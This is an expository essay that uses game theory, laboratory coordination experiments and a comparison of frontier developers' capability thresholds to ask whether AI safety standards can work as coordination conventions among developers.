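# Whether AI safety standards can function as coordination conventions among developers

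## Coordination problems, conventions and safety standards

AI safety standards are stated rules or measures for testing, safeguarding, reporting on or withholding AI models, and they apply to more than one developer. The developers that matter most here are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Each of these three companies publishes a safety framework, a policy on how it tests its models for severe risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and what it does when it finds them. The frameworks overlap a good deal, and each company has reasons to care what its rivals' frameworks contain and whether its rivals follow them.

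The standards at issue are thresholds, evaluation norms, and reporting standards. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which a framework requires stronger safeguards, and a compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a rule applies to the model. Evaluation norms cover testing, including which tests a developer runs, when it runs them, and how much outside assessors get to see. Reporting standards specify what a developer tells the public or a government about its models, their risks, and any incidents.

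Safety testing takes time and money, so a company that spends an extra month on it may lose customers to one that doesn't. A developer that would test thoroughly if everyone did might therefore cut its tests if nobody else tested. Whether a common standard helps depends on what sort of problem the developers have. If each company's best choice depends on what it expects the others to choose, and more than one outcome would be stable, they have a coordination problem, and settling what everyone expects may be enough to solve it. If each company gains by testing less whatever the others do, changing expectations won't help much. Philosophers and game theorists who study conventions can distinguish these situations fairly precisely.

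### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling began with cases in which people want to match each other's choices but cannot talk. For example, a man and his wife lose each other in a department store. Guessing where she would naturally go doesn't help him, because she is heading wherever she thinks he will go, and that depends on where she thinks he expects her to go. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. Schelling called such an option a focal point.

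He tried puzzles of this sort on a few dozen people, by his own account an unscientific sample. In one, they had to meet somebody in New York City without having agreed on a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. The respondents were from New Haven, Connecticut, which may well have mattered, since what stands out depends on who is looking. When asked to name the same side of a coin as a partner, 36 of 42 said heads. People also coordinate more easily on an option that is the only one of its type. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

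Schelling thought focal points also influence people who can talk to each other. Negotiators tend toward round numbers, equal shares and the terms of the last deal, and a mediator's proposal often wins because it is obvious to both sides and no alternative is equally obvious. A negotiator who has demanded 60 percent can retreat to 50 and hold there, but if he retreats to 49, the other side will expect him to keep conceding. Developers may likewise agree on a safety threshold because it is round or familiar, and neither quality is evidence that danger begins there.

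### Lewis's definition of a convention

A focal point explains how people might reach a solution once. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis took up Schelling's coordination games and asked why people keep following a solution after they reach it. In his standard example, drivers care little whether they drive on the left or the right, so long as everyone does the same. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes his account as arguably the received view in philosophy.

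Lewis's definition covers a regularity in the behavior of a group whose members keep meeting the same kind of situation. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces, the regularity is a convention if five things are true:

1. Everyone conforms to it. Drivers in the United States keep to the right.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform. A driver coming up to a blind bend counts on the oncoming car to be on its own side.
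3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Some drivers may have a slight leaning toward one side, but they all rank "everyone on the same side" far above a mixture.
4. Provided that at least all but one conform, everyone prefers that everyone conform. Nobody wants to be the lone driver on the left, and nobody wants anyone else to be.
5. There is an incompatible regularity about which people would feel the same way if it had caught on. If almost all Americans drove on the left, as the British do, each would want every last driver on the left.

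All five conditions must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

A convention does not require an agreement, though it can begin with one. Lewis describes four campers who agree to look for firewood in different directions. Years later, they have forgotten the agreement, and a newcomer who never promised anything has replaced one of them. Each still goes in his own direction because he knows he will have that ground to himself, and by then the practice is a convention. Lewis also describes firms that follow a price leader because the law would treat an agreement on prices as a conspiracy. AI companies also face antitrust law, and one of them could similarly publish a practice and wait to see whether others copy it.

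Critics have challenged nearly every part of the definition. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objects that conventions concern what people ought to do as well as what they do. Andrei Marmor objects that the rules of chess are conventions but don't solve a coordination problem. He draws on John Searle's distinction between regulative and constitutive rules. A regulative rule, such as a speed limit, governs conduct that could exist without the rule. A constitutive rule makes something count as what it is. For example, no arrangement of pieces on a board would be checkmate without the rules of chess.

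### Three games between two companies

Suppose companies A and B are each about to release a model. Each can put strong safeguards in place first, or skip them. The payoffs below are invented, with A's first in each pair.

| | B safeguards | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A safeguards** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A skips** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B safeguards, A gets 4 by safeguarding and 3 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 2 by skipping and 0 by safeguarding. Two outcomes are therefore stable: both companies safeguard, or both skip. Each company prefers the first. This is an assurance game, also called the stag hunt after Rousseau's hunters, who can bring down a stag if they all stay with the hunt but can each catch a hare alone.

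How sure of B does A have to be? Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the general comparison. Let p be the probability, as A sees it, that B will safeguard. Safeguarding earns A 4 with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages 4p. Skipping earns 3 with probability p and 2 with probability 1 − p, which averages 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Safeguarding pays when

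4p > p + 2, that is, when p > 2/3.

A company in this position might sincerely want the safe outcome, believe there is a 60 percent chance that its rival will adopt safeguards, and still skip its own.

The two-thirds threshold depends on the payoffs. It falls to one-half if mutual safeguarding is worth 5 instead of 4, if safeguarding alone is worth 1 instead of 0, or if the payoff drops by one point either for skipping alone or for both skipping. Askell and colleagues call these four factors shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside, respectively. They add a fifth, high trust, which means a larger p.

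Coordination is harder with more rivals. Suppose A's safeguards are worthwhile only if five other companies do the same, and A gives each of them an independent 90 percent chance of doing so. The chance that all five comply is about 59 percent, so A skips the safeguards. Lewis gives an extreme version, in which a millionaire offers to divide his fortune among a thousand men if every one of them first sends him $10. Lewis says he would keep his $10.

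The outcome changes if the payoff for skipping alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first company to release now captures most of the market, and the other payoffs stay the same. If B safeguards, A gets 5 by skipping and only 4 by safeguarding; if B skips, A is still better off skipping. Safeguarding would be better for A only if 4p > 5p + 2(1 − p), which requires p > 2, and a probability cannot exceed 1. A therefore skips even if it is certain that B will safeguard. Both companies skip and get 2 each, although they would each get 4 if both safeguarded.

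That is the prisoner's dilemma, and shared expectations alone cannot solve it. The payoffs have to change. A penalty of 2 for skipping alone would lower that payoff from 5 back to 3 and restore the assurance game. Repetition can also make safeguarding the better plan. If B responds to a skip by skipping in every later round, A gains 1 once and then loses 2 per round, so A does better by safeguarding as long as the chance of each further round is above one-third. But B has to notice the skip, which is far from certain when the safeguard is an internal test that nobody outside the company sees. Askell and colleagues also point out that very fast progress would make development more like a single round, with little opportunity to retaliate.

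In the assurance game, mutual skipping is stable, but it is not a convention in Lewis's sense. Lewis requires people to want one another to conform, and a company that skips would prefer its rival to safeguard, because it would then get 3 instead of 2. So the alternative that makes mutual safeguarding conventional has to be some other way of safeguarding, not mutual skipping.

Suppose companies A and B have each designed a test for dangerous biological knowledge. Buyers and regulators would trust the results more if both used the same test, but each company would prefer its own.

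| | B uses A's test | B uses B's test |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's test** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses B's test** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Both matching outcomes are stable, and in either one each company wants the other to keep using the shared test, so either could become a convention by Lewis's definition. Reaching one of them is the hard part. With these numbers, A should adopt B's test only if it thinks B is more than 60 percent likely to insist on it.

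Schelling tried a similar game in which two players had to name the same side of a coin. Heads paid $3 to the first player and $2 to the second, and tails paid the reverse. Heads was chosen by 16 of the 22 people in the favored role and, more surprisingly, by 15 of the 22 in the other. Most of the disadvantaged players accepted the smaller prize because everyone would expect heads. If AI companies behave at all similarly, the first company to release a usable test may find that its rivals adopt it, even if they don't much like it. That would benefit the company, so each one has a motive largely unrelated to safety for promoting its own design.

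Real developers don't have a table of their payoffs. Askell and colleagues treat it as an open question whether AI development will produce a collective action problem, and how bad one would be. Beliefs about payoffs can also cause the problem even when the actual payoffs don't. Suppose A's payoff for skipping alone is 3, but A suspects that B's is 5. A will then expect B to skip, so A's best reply is to skip as well, even if the suspicion is wrong.

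### What early writers hoped for

In 2019 the idea that standards could help AI developers coordinate was mostly a hope. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, called standards "an institution for coordination" and argued that international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) could build trust among competing labs. Full openness about advanced systems might be dangerous, but by publicly committing to a specific standard, a lab could show rivals something about its practices without disclosing everything.

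Cihon's report distinguishes network standards from enforced ones. With a network standard, such as a Wi-Fi protocol, everyone gains from matching everyone else, so once somebody sets the standard, nobody has to police it. Pollution rules need enforcement by audits, regulators or insistent customers, because each firm would rather pollute and leave the restraint to others. Cihon expected safety standards for basic AI research to need similar outside pressure, and did not expect that pressure to arise unless the AI community worked for it. The report's main precedent is ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, although certifying a single facility could cost upwards of $100,000. It spread good practice among middling firms but, as Cihon admits, did not solve the larger environmental problems.

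Even network standards involve conflict. Cihon gives the example of 5G mobile technology, where everyone gains from a single global standard but the owners of the patents in it gain more than the rest.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, put more weight on the developers' beliefs about one another. They wanted companies to make their shared worries about safety common knowledge, work together on research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward those that kept to high standards. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers, explained that companies could cooperate by taking suitable precautions while still competing, and that they would do so more readily if they were confident that their competitors would too. One of its examples is the USB connector. A manufacturer gains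 nothing by departing from the standard, because its plugs would no longer fit.

The USB comparison is a bit weak, because a plug that doesn't fit is useless to the company that made it, while a model that skipped a safety test may still sell well. Askell and colleagues offer a better precedent in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident to inspect its own plants. They note that people generally rate it above Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, and suggest that one reason is the backing of a government regulator that can impose real sanctions. If that is the explanation, the nuclear case supports Cihon's view that safety standards need enforcement more than it supports the hope that trust will be enough.

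In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung renewed the call, arguing that established standards would give outsiders a "floor" against which to judge developers, even where the law required nothing. A commenter who said they had written the earlier report agreed with much of this but said that standards usually spread good practice from the leaders to everyone else and have trouble influencing the leaders themselves, which is an especially bad problem for frontier AI.

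### Four tests

Companies can all do the same thing for many reasons, including being subject to the same law, serving the same customer or imitating one another. Four questions, the first three adapted from Lewis, help to decide whether a safety standard works as a convention.

1. Does each developer prefer to comply if the others do? In a prisoner's dilemma the answer is no. Legal penalties can make it hard to tell, but Lewis has a useful way of thinking about them. The highway patrol punishes people who drive on the wrong side, yet nearly everyone would keep to the right without it, so the punishments don't make the practice any less conventional. If developers would abandon a safeguard as soon as the law lapsed, even with every rival still using it, then the law was holding the practice up.

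2. Could another standard have served? There may be no good substitute for testing a model before release, but the particular test, the number in a threshold and the deadline for a report could usually have been different. The answer will often be a matter of degree. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that almost everything is at least a little conventional.

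3. Do developers expect one another to comply, and is it publicly known whether they do? A published promise gets only part of the way, because rivals also need some means of checking it. Strict common knowledge is probably too much to ask of companies that guard their secrets (some philosophers think it is too much to ask of anyone). A reasonable substitute is that each developer can see what the others do and knows that they can see what it does.

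4. Does the practice survive a visible breach? One car on the wrong side of the road doesn't send everyone else over to join it. With AI developers it is less clear what would happen, since trust can unravel: one company's lapse gives the next a reason to doubt the rest. The things to look for after a breach are whether the other companies carry on complying, and whether they treat what happened as a violation or as permission. A practice that nobody has yet broken in public may be robust, or it may just never have cost anyone much to follow.

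## What laboratory coordination games show

Schelling called his own sample unscientific. Economists have since tested similar puzzles on students in controlled experiments, usually for small sums of money, and the results only partly support him. People are good at matching each other's choices when nobody minds which option they settle on. They do much worse when the options favor different players, or when one cautious player can spoil the outcome for everyone. AI developers may well face both problems.

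### Matching on a label

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested Schelling's idea in pure coordination games, where players care only about matching. In their companion paper, *Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games* (1994), the options differed only in their labels, so players had to rely on a shared sense of what stands out, and they generally managed to match. According to the review *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, other researchers have widely replicated these results, and people find focal points easily in such games.

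Researchers usually measure success by calculating how often participants would match if each were paired with every other. If 76 percent choose X and 24 percent choose Y, the chance that two people match is 0.76 × 0.76 (both choose X) plus 0.24 × 0.24 (both choose Y), or about 64 percent. If everyone flipped a coin, it would be 50 percent.

### When one option slightly favors one player

In the simplest version of the main experiment in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008), each participant circled X or Y on a sheet of paper, knowing that an anonymous classmate was doing the same. If they circled the same letter, each won $5; otherwise neither won anything. X stands out a little more than Y, and most people chose it. In the other versions, matching on X paid player 2 more and matching on Y paid player 1 more, by ten cents, $1 or $5.

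| Both choose X (player 1, player 2) | Both choose Y (player 1, player 2) | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs made people match less often than they would have by flipping coins. An unpaid pilot in Chicago had a similar result. With equal imaginary payoffs of $100, 90 percent of people chose to meet at the Sears Tower rather than the little-known AT&T Building across the street. When one player would get $101, only about 60 percent did.

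In the second row of the table, most people on each side chose the option that favored the other side. When the gap was a dollar or more, most chose the option that favored themselves. Crawford (2008), in *Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking*, explains the reversal by supposing that people reason only a step or two ahead. Suppose player 1 thinks her partner has a 52 percent chance of choosing X, the option that pays the partner more. Choosing X then earns her 0.52 × $5 = $2.60 on average, and choosing Y earns 0.48 × $5.10 = $2.45, so she picks X. If Y pays her $6, it earns 0.48 × $6 = $2.88 on average, and she picks Y. A player who thinks one step further expects her partner to reason this way and makes the opposite choice. With 70 percent of people taking one step and 30 percent taking two, the model comes fairly close to the observed choices, but it produces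 the reversal only if the assumed chance is in the very narrow range between 50.5 and 54.5 percent.

van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, repeated the experiment with 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg. They put the students in teams of two and had each write a message to persuade a teammate, which let the researchers read the reasoning. The expected match rate was 93 percent with equal payoffs and 49 or 50 percent with unequal ones, even when the gap was worth four euro cents. The odd reversal did not reappear: a small majority on each side favored its own option whatever the gap. So the drop in coordination looks solid, and the explanation for the ten-cent case less so.

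The messages suggest that unequal payoffs changed what people thought about. Among messages with at least a hint of strategic reasoning, 48 of 56 started from the prominence of X when payoffs were equal. With the four-cent gap, only 9 of 92 did, and 70 started from the idea that people go for the higher payoff. One student wrote that four cents weren't worth fighting over, that the other team would think so too and give in, and that their own team should therefore take the better-paid option.

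Both sets of researchers also used a pie with three slices, two of them alike and the third in a different position and color. When matching on either of the similar slices paid each player 6 and matching on the odd one paid 5, the expected match rate was only 35 percent in the original experiment and 43 percent in the replication. Two players who both chose the odd slice would each get 5, while two who picked at random between the better slices would match half the time and average 3. Developers could make the same mistake by passing over an adequate but famous test and choosing among several excellent ones.

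These results weaken the earlier suggestion, based on Schelling's coin game, that rivals will adopt whichever safety test is most prominent. By the measure used here, even Schelling's players would have matched only 58 percent of the time. However, all these players chose at the same time. If one company publishes its test and visibly commits to it, a rival that mainly wants to match no longer has to guess. Sharing the benefits more evenly might also help. In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) found that people more readily reason about what is best for the group when that outcome also pays the players more equally than the alternatives.

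### The minimum-effort game

van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied a game in which everyone wants the same outcome and large groups still fail to reach it. Without talking, each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7, which represents effort. The payoff in dollars is

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

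If 15 people all pick 7, each gets 0.60 + 1.40 − 0.70 = $1.30. If 14 of them pick 7 and one picks 1, the 14 get 0.60 + 0.20 − 0.70 = $0.10 each, and the cautious player gets 0.60 + 0.20 − 0.10 = $0.70. The cautious player would have earned $1.30 by picking 7, but the other 14 now have good reason to pick lower numbers in the next round. Any number is stable once the whole group has settled on it, because a player who moves alone from 7 to 6, or from 1 to 2, loses ten cents.

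Van Huyck and colleagues ran seven groups of 14 to 16 people, and after the third round the lowest number chosen in every group was 1. Fixed pairs did far better, with 12 of 14 reaching 7. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) combines these results with those of later studies. The table gives each group's lowest number in the fifth round.

| Group size | Groups | Lowest number was 7 | Lowest number was 1 |
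|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes the pattern to strategic uncertainty, meaning that players don't know what the others will do. This uncertainty matters more in larger groups. If the others will each pick either 7 or 1, picking 1 earns a certain $0.70, while picking 7 earns $1.30 if they all pick 7 and $0.10 otherwise. Picking 7 therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that they all pick 7 is above one-half. A single partner has to be more than 50 percent likely to pick 7, but with five others deciding independently, each has to be more than 87 percent likely, and with 14 others, more than 95 percent. The number of frontier developers probably puts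 them in the middle of the table, where the results are already poor.

### The least careful developer

A common argument about AI catastrophes is that the world is only as safe as its least careful developer. If one company's model helps someone start a pandemic, everybody suffers, however careful the other companies were. The argument has some merit, but it resembles the game only loosely.

Extra care by one AI developer usually reduces risk even when others are careless, whereas in the game any effort above the group's minimum is wasted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five developers has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it is careful and a 10 percent chance if it is careless, and that these risks are independent. If all five are careless, the total risk is 41 percent. If one becomes careful, the total falls to about 36 percent, although the minimum level of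 care hasn't changed. If four are already careful and the fifth joins them, it falls from 17 percent to just under 10, so care is worth somewhat more when the others are careful too.

A careless company with a weak model may endanger nobody, so the relevant minimum is the lowest level of care among developers whose models could do serious damage. Other kinds of safety work depend on the best contribution instead of the worst. If one company publishes a good way to detect deception by models, all the others can use it.

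The difference in incentives is more worrying. A player who picks 1 gains nothing when the others pick 7, whereas a developer that skips safeguards may win its rivals' customers. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would also fall on people outside the industry, so a company's own payoff would not reflect much of it. Large groups fail at the minimum-effort game even without these incentives. Laboratory groups can also see the result of each round and try again, which developers may not be able to do after a catastrophe.

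The weakest-link comparison probably fits public trust better. One company's accident could bring distrust and hurried regulation on the whole industry, including firms that had done everything right.

Developers may sometimes look to typical practice rather than the worst practice. Crawford's lecture on reasoning in unfamiliar games describes an experiment in which seven people chose effort levels from 1 to 14, and each person's payoff depended on their own choice and the group's median. One person's low effort couldn't pull the group down, but the group's first choices mattered a great deal. If the median is 7, the best reply is 5, which leads in later rounds to 4 and then 3, where everyone earns 60 points. If the median is 8, the best replies rise through 10 and 11 to 12, where everyone earns 112. Groups almost always settled on the outcome their first choices pointed toward. For developers,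 this would make the habits of the first few years unusually important.

### Talk, growth and committed minorities

Weber cites evidence that talking before play helps small groups, but large groups in the minimum-effort game still find coordination difficult when they can communicate.

The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that players in some assurance games have a reason to make promises they don't intend to keep. In the earlier game between companies A and B, even a company that skips safeguards wants its rival to adopt them. Company A would therefore promise to adopt safeguards even if it planned to skip them, so B learns little from the promise. Someone planning to pick 1 in the minimum-effort game has no such reason to mislead, because the payoff is $0.70 whatever the others pick. Talk may therefore be less trustworthy among AI developers than among the students.

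Weber had more success by letting groups grow slowly. In five control sessions, 12 students played together from the start, and the lowest number fell to 1 every time. In nine other sessions, two students began alone and the rest joined over many rounds, almost always one at a time. The newcomers had seen the result of every earlier round, and everyone knew that they had. When these groups reached 12 members, the lowest number was still 7 in three groups, was 5, 4 and 3 in one group each, and was 1 in the other three. In three further sessions, the newcomers waited in another room and knew nothing of the earlier results. The lowest number in all three had fallen to 1 by the time the group had eight members.

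The evidence is only suggestive because there were so few sessions. When each session counts as one observation, the difference between slow growth and the control groups is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Players can also learn to expect coordination to worsen as a group grows. In one session, the lowest number dropped by one whenever somebody joined, until the players began lowering their choices in advance. In a related experiment, Weber put a participant in charge of each group's expansion. All four managers expanded too fast at first, though two started again more slowly and built groups of 12 that held at 6 and 7.

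Letting members choose their groups may work better than a fixed schedule. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) ran a version of the game with economies of scale in which people could leave groups and groups could merge. Most communities ended up with large, efficient groups. These grew from small groups whose members seemed to expect full effort and to trust one another not to panic at an occasional dip. A few developers with a demanding standard could try something similar, admitting others after seeing their records, but those others would need a reason to join.

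These results don't show how a large group can escape a bad convention it already has. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) studied how a determined minority can replace one convention with another. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and each named a picture of a face, winning money if their names matched and losing some if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name.

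In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent of the population, an average of only 6 percent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25 percent or more, between 72 and 100 percent of the other members adopted it. One matched pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra one.

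A quarter of a group can lead the rest to switch to a new name. In the researchers' model, people choose whichever name has worked best in their last dozen or so encounters. If 25 percent of the people one meets use the new name, the chance that it will come up in at least 7 of 12 encounters is about 1 in 70. At 15 percent, the chance is about 1 in 1,500. Each person who switches makes the new name more common, which makes others more likely to switch.

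Centola and colleagues warn that 25 percent is not a universal figure, and their result does not show that two out of eight AI companies can set a standard for the rest. The participants didn't know how large their group was and had no reason to care which name won. The confederates could keep mismatching indefinitely, whereas a company that holds to an unpopular practice bears the expense every quarter. Committed minorities are also far less powerful in the minimum-effort game, where even 14 people out of 15 cannot raise the lowest number if the last one refuses. Committed minorities have a better chance with a practice such as a common reporting format, which benefits a company whenever it deals with a partner that accepts it. They could also spread a worse practice in the same way.

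### From students to companies

AI companies have far more money at stake than these students did, but that may not help them coordinate where their interests differ. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the stakes in games much like Crawford and colleagues' and found that larger sums led more people to coordinate on the salient option when payoffs were equal, but didn't change the match rate when payoffs were unequal. Even the larger sums were still laboratory stakes.

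Repeated dealings are more promising. A few of van Elten and Penczynski's students suggested their own rules, such as taking turns getting the higher payoff. Developers could do something similar by adopting one company's biology test and another's cybersecurity test. They can also negotiate for months before choosing, as far as their antitrust lawyers allow. Focal points can still matter in these negotiations. Schelling argued that if talks have a fixed deadline, each side must choose at the last moment without hearing from the other, and an option that would stand out then already has an advantage earlier in the talks.

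Experience should also help developers coordinate. Crawford uses the model of shallow reasoning to explain how people first respond to an unfamiliar situation, and accepts that in a stable setting they eventually learn to predict one another. Frontier developers have dealt with each other for years, but their setting is hardly stable, because new models keep changing what there is to test and how much developers lose by delaying.

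The students had a large advantage over the companies because they knew the payoffs. In the minimum-effort game, they also learned the lowest number chosen after every round. An AI company has to estimate what its rivals stand to gain from a shortcut, and may never find out whether they took it. Coordination in Weber's groups broke down when newcomers couldn't see what had happened before they arrived, even though the newcomers knew the payoffs and saw every later result.

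## Capability and compute thresholds

Published thresholds could make AI developers easier for their rivals to predict. If a company states in advance how dangerous a model must be before stronger safeguards apply, its rivals may also be able to tell when it doesn't meet that commitment. To do so, they need a threshold definite enough for an outsider to apply. Companies' own capability thresholds describe dangerous abilities, and outsiders often can't tell whether a model has them. Compute thresholds, which appear mainly in laws, are much easier to apply but indicate danger less reliably.

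### What twelve frameworks have in common

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted the elements these policies shared.

| Element | Frameworks with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
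| Accountability arrangements | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company promises some safeguards, accountability and a way of revising its policy, but fewer commit to anything that could stop a release or a training run. Magic and xAI set capability thresholds but, according to METR, don't commit to drawing out a model's full abilities in testing, so one of their models could score below a threshold because the testing was too weak.

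Frameworks with the same parts can also set quite different thresholds. METR itself cautions that each policy is unique. For example, it listed cyber operations among the risks that Anthropic's policy covered, but in the version it counted, Anthropic had written that the exact threshold and safeguards for cyber were "not clear at present." Two months later Anthropic dropped the category, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out.

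The counts also don't show that the companies are following a convention. The companies had METR's template to copy, most of them made the same promise at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and California now requires large developers to publish a framework that covers thresholds. They would write similar documents even if none of them cared what the others did.

### What triggers each company's safeguards

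Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all watch for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Anterola and colleagues compared their wording in July 2026, but some of it is now out of date. They used versions 3.0 and 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (first issued as Anthropic, 2023), which reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026. The recent changes in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) include new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, but none for cyber. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, though OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds in September. The table paraphrases the versions in the July comparison.

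| | Anthropic (April 2026; cyber, February 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | Lower: significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophe. Upper: the same for expert-backed teams, with harm far beyond COVID-19 | High: meaningful help for novices to create known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering itself | Enough help for actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
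| **Cyber** | None | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of vulnerabilities. Critical: does this unaided against many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| **AI research** | Progress at twice the rate expected without AI's contribution, plausibly because of automation | A generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI use has made progress substantially faster than historical rates |

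OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by capabilities, which a tester can compare, at least roughly, with what a model does in a controlled exercise. Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by an outcome, added harm, so applying it requires estimating who would use the model and what they would have achieved without it. A model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. For AI research, all three companies define their thresholds by an outcome, the speed of progress.

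Developers also attach different consequences to their thresholds. OpenAI requires safeguards before release and security controls during development for a model that reaches High. For one that reaches Critical, it requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans a release. Google DeepMind treats its thresholds as the points at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and it ties the one for AI research to a particular level of security. Anthropic used to attach required safeguards to each threshold. For biology, version 3.2 of its policy instead calls for "a compelling argument" that the model doesn't significantly raise the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. Anthropic makes that judgment in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model. A rival would find it hard to predict from this standard what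 Anthropic will do.

The differences in cyber thresholds had a visible effect in April 2026. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI classed its model as High, added safeguards and started an access program for trusted users. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, although its model did better on the test. It was free to take precautions, but its policy gave rivals no reason to expect any.

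A similar gap opened at the next level up, Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated August 18, disclosed early evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might reach Critical. On September 1, *Path to Astra* concluded that it did, making it the first OpenAI model to do so. Honoring this threshold takes extra compute; according to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent overhead. In the July comparison, neither rival had an equivalent to Critical, so OpenAI could not have learned from their frameworks what they would do at the same point. Rewriting the framework just as a model reaches its top level may be sensible, since OpenAI has presumably learned a good deal, but it also makes the framework a poorer guide to what the company will do.

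The companies agree more closely on biology, at least about the lower threshold, which all three define in terms of help for people without much expertise. But they aren't sure how to apply it. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes even the lower threshold. It added that many models already passed the upper one if its wording was taken "at face value," and that it would probably revise the wording. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model met that threshold. Such caution is welcome, but when a company declares a threshold crossed as a precaution, its rivals learn more about how cautious the company is than about what the model can do.

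### A common minimum

Anterola and colleagues propose "harmonization," which would replace this patchwork with a common minimum threshold and a shared procedure for measuring whether a model has reached it. Any company could still set a stricter threshold. They argue that when thresholds cannot be compared, a company can loosen its own while claiming to be as safe as everyone else, and its competitors then feel pressure to loosen theirs too.

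For misuse of a model by criminals or terrorists, they translate each threshold into expected harm, which for a given type of attack is

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year without AI, 2 percent succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. Expected harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $1 million = $20 million. With a new model, they make 1,500 attempts and 3 percent succeed, so expected harm is 1,500 × 0.03 × $1 million = $45 million. The model's added harm is the difference, $25 million. The extra attempts alone would have added $10 million, and so would the higher success rate alone. The remaining $5 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often. The model's total added harm is the sum of these differences across all types of attack.

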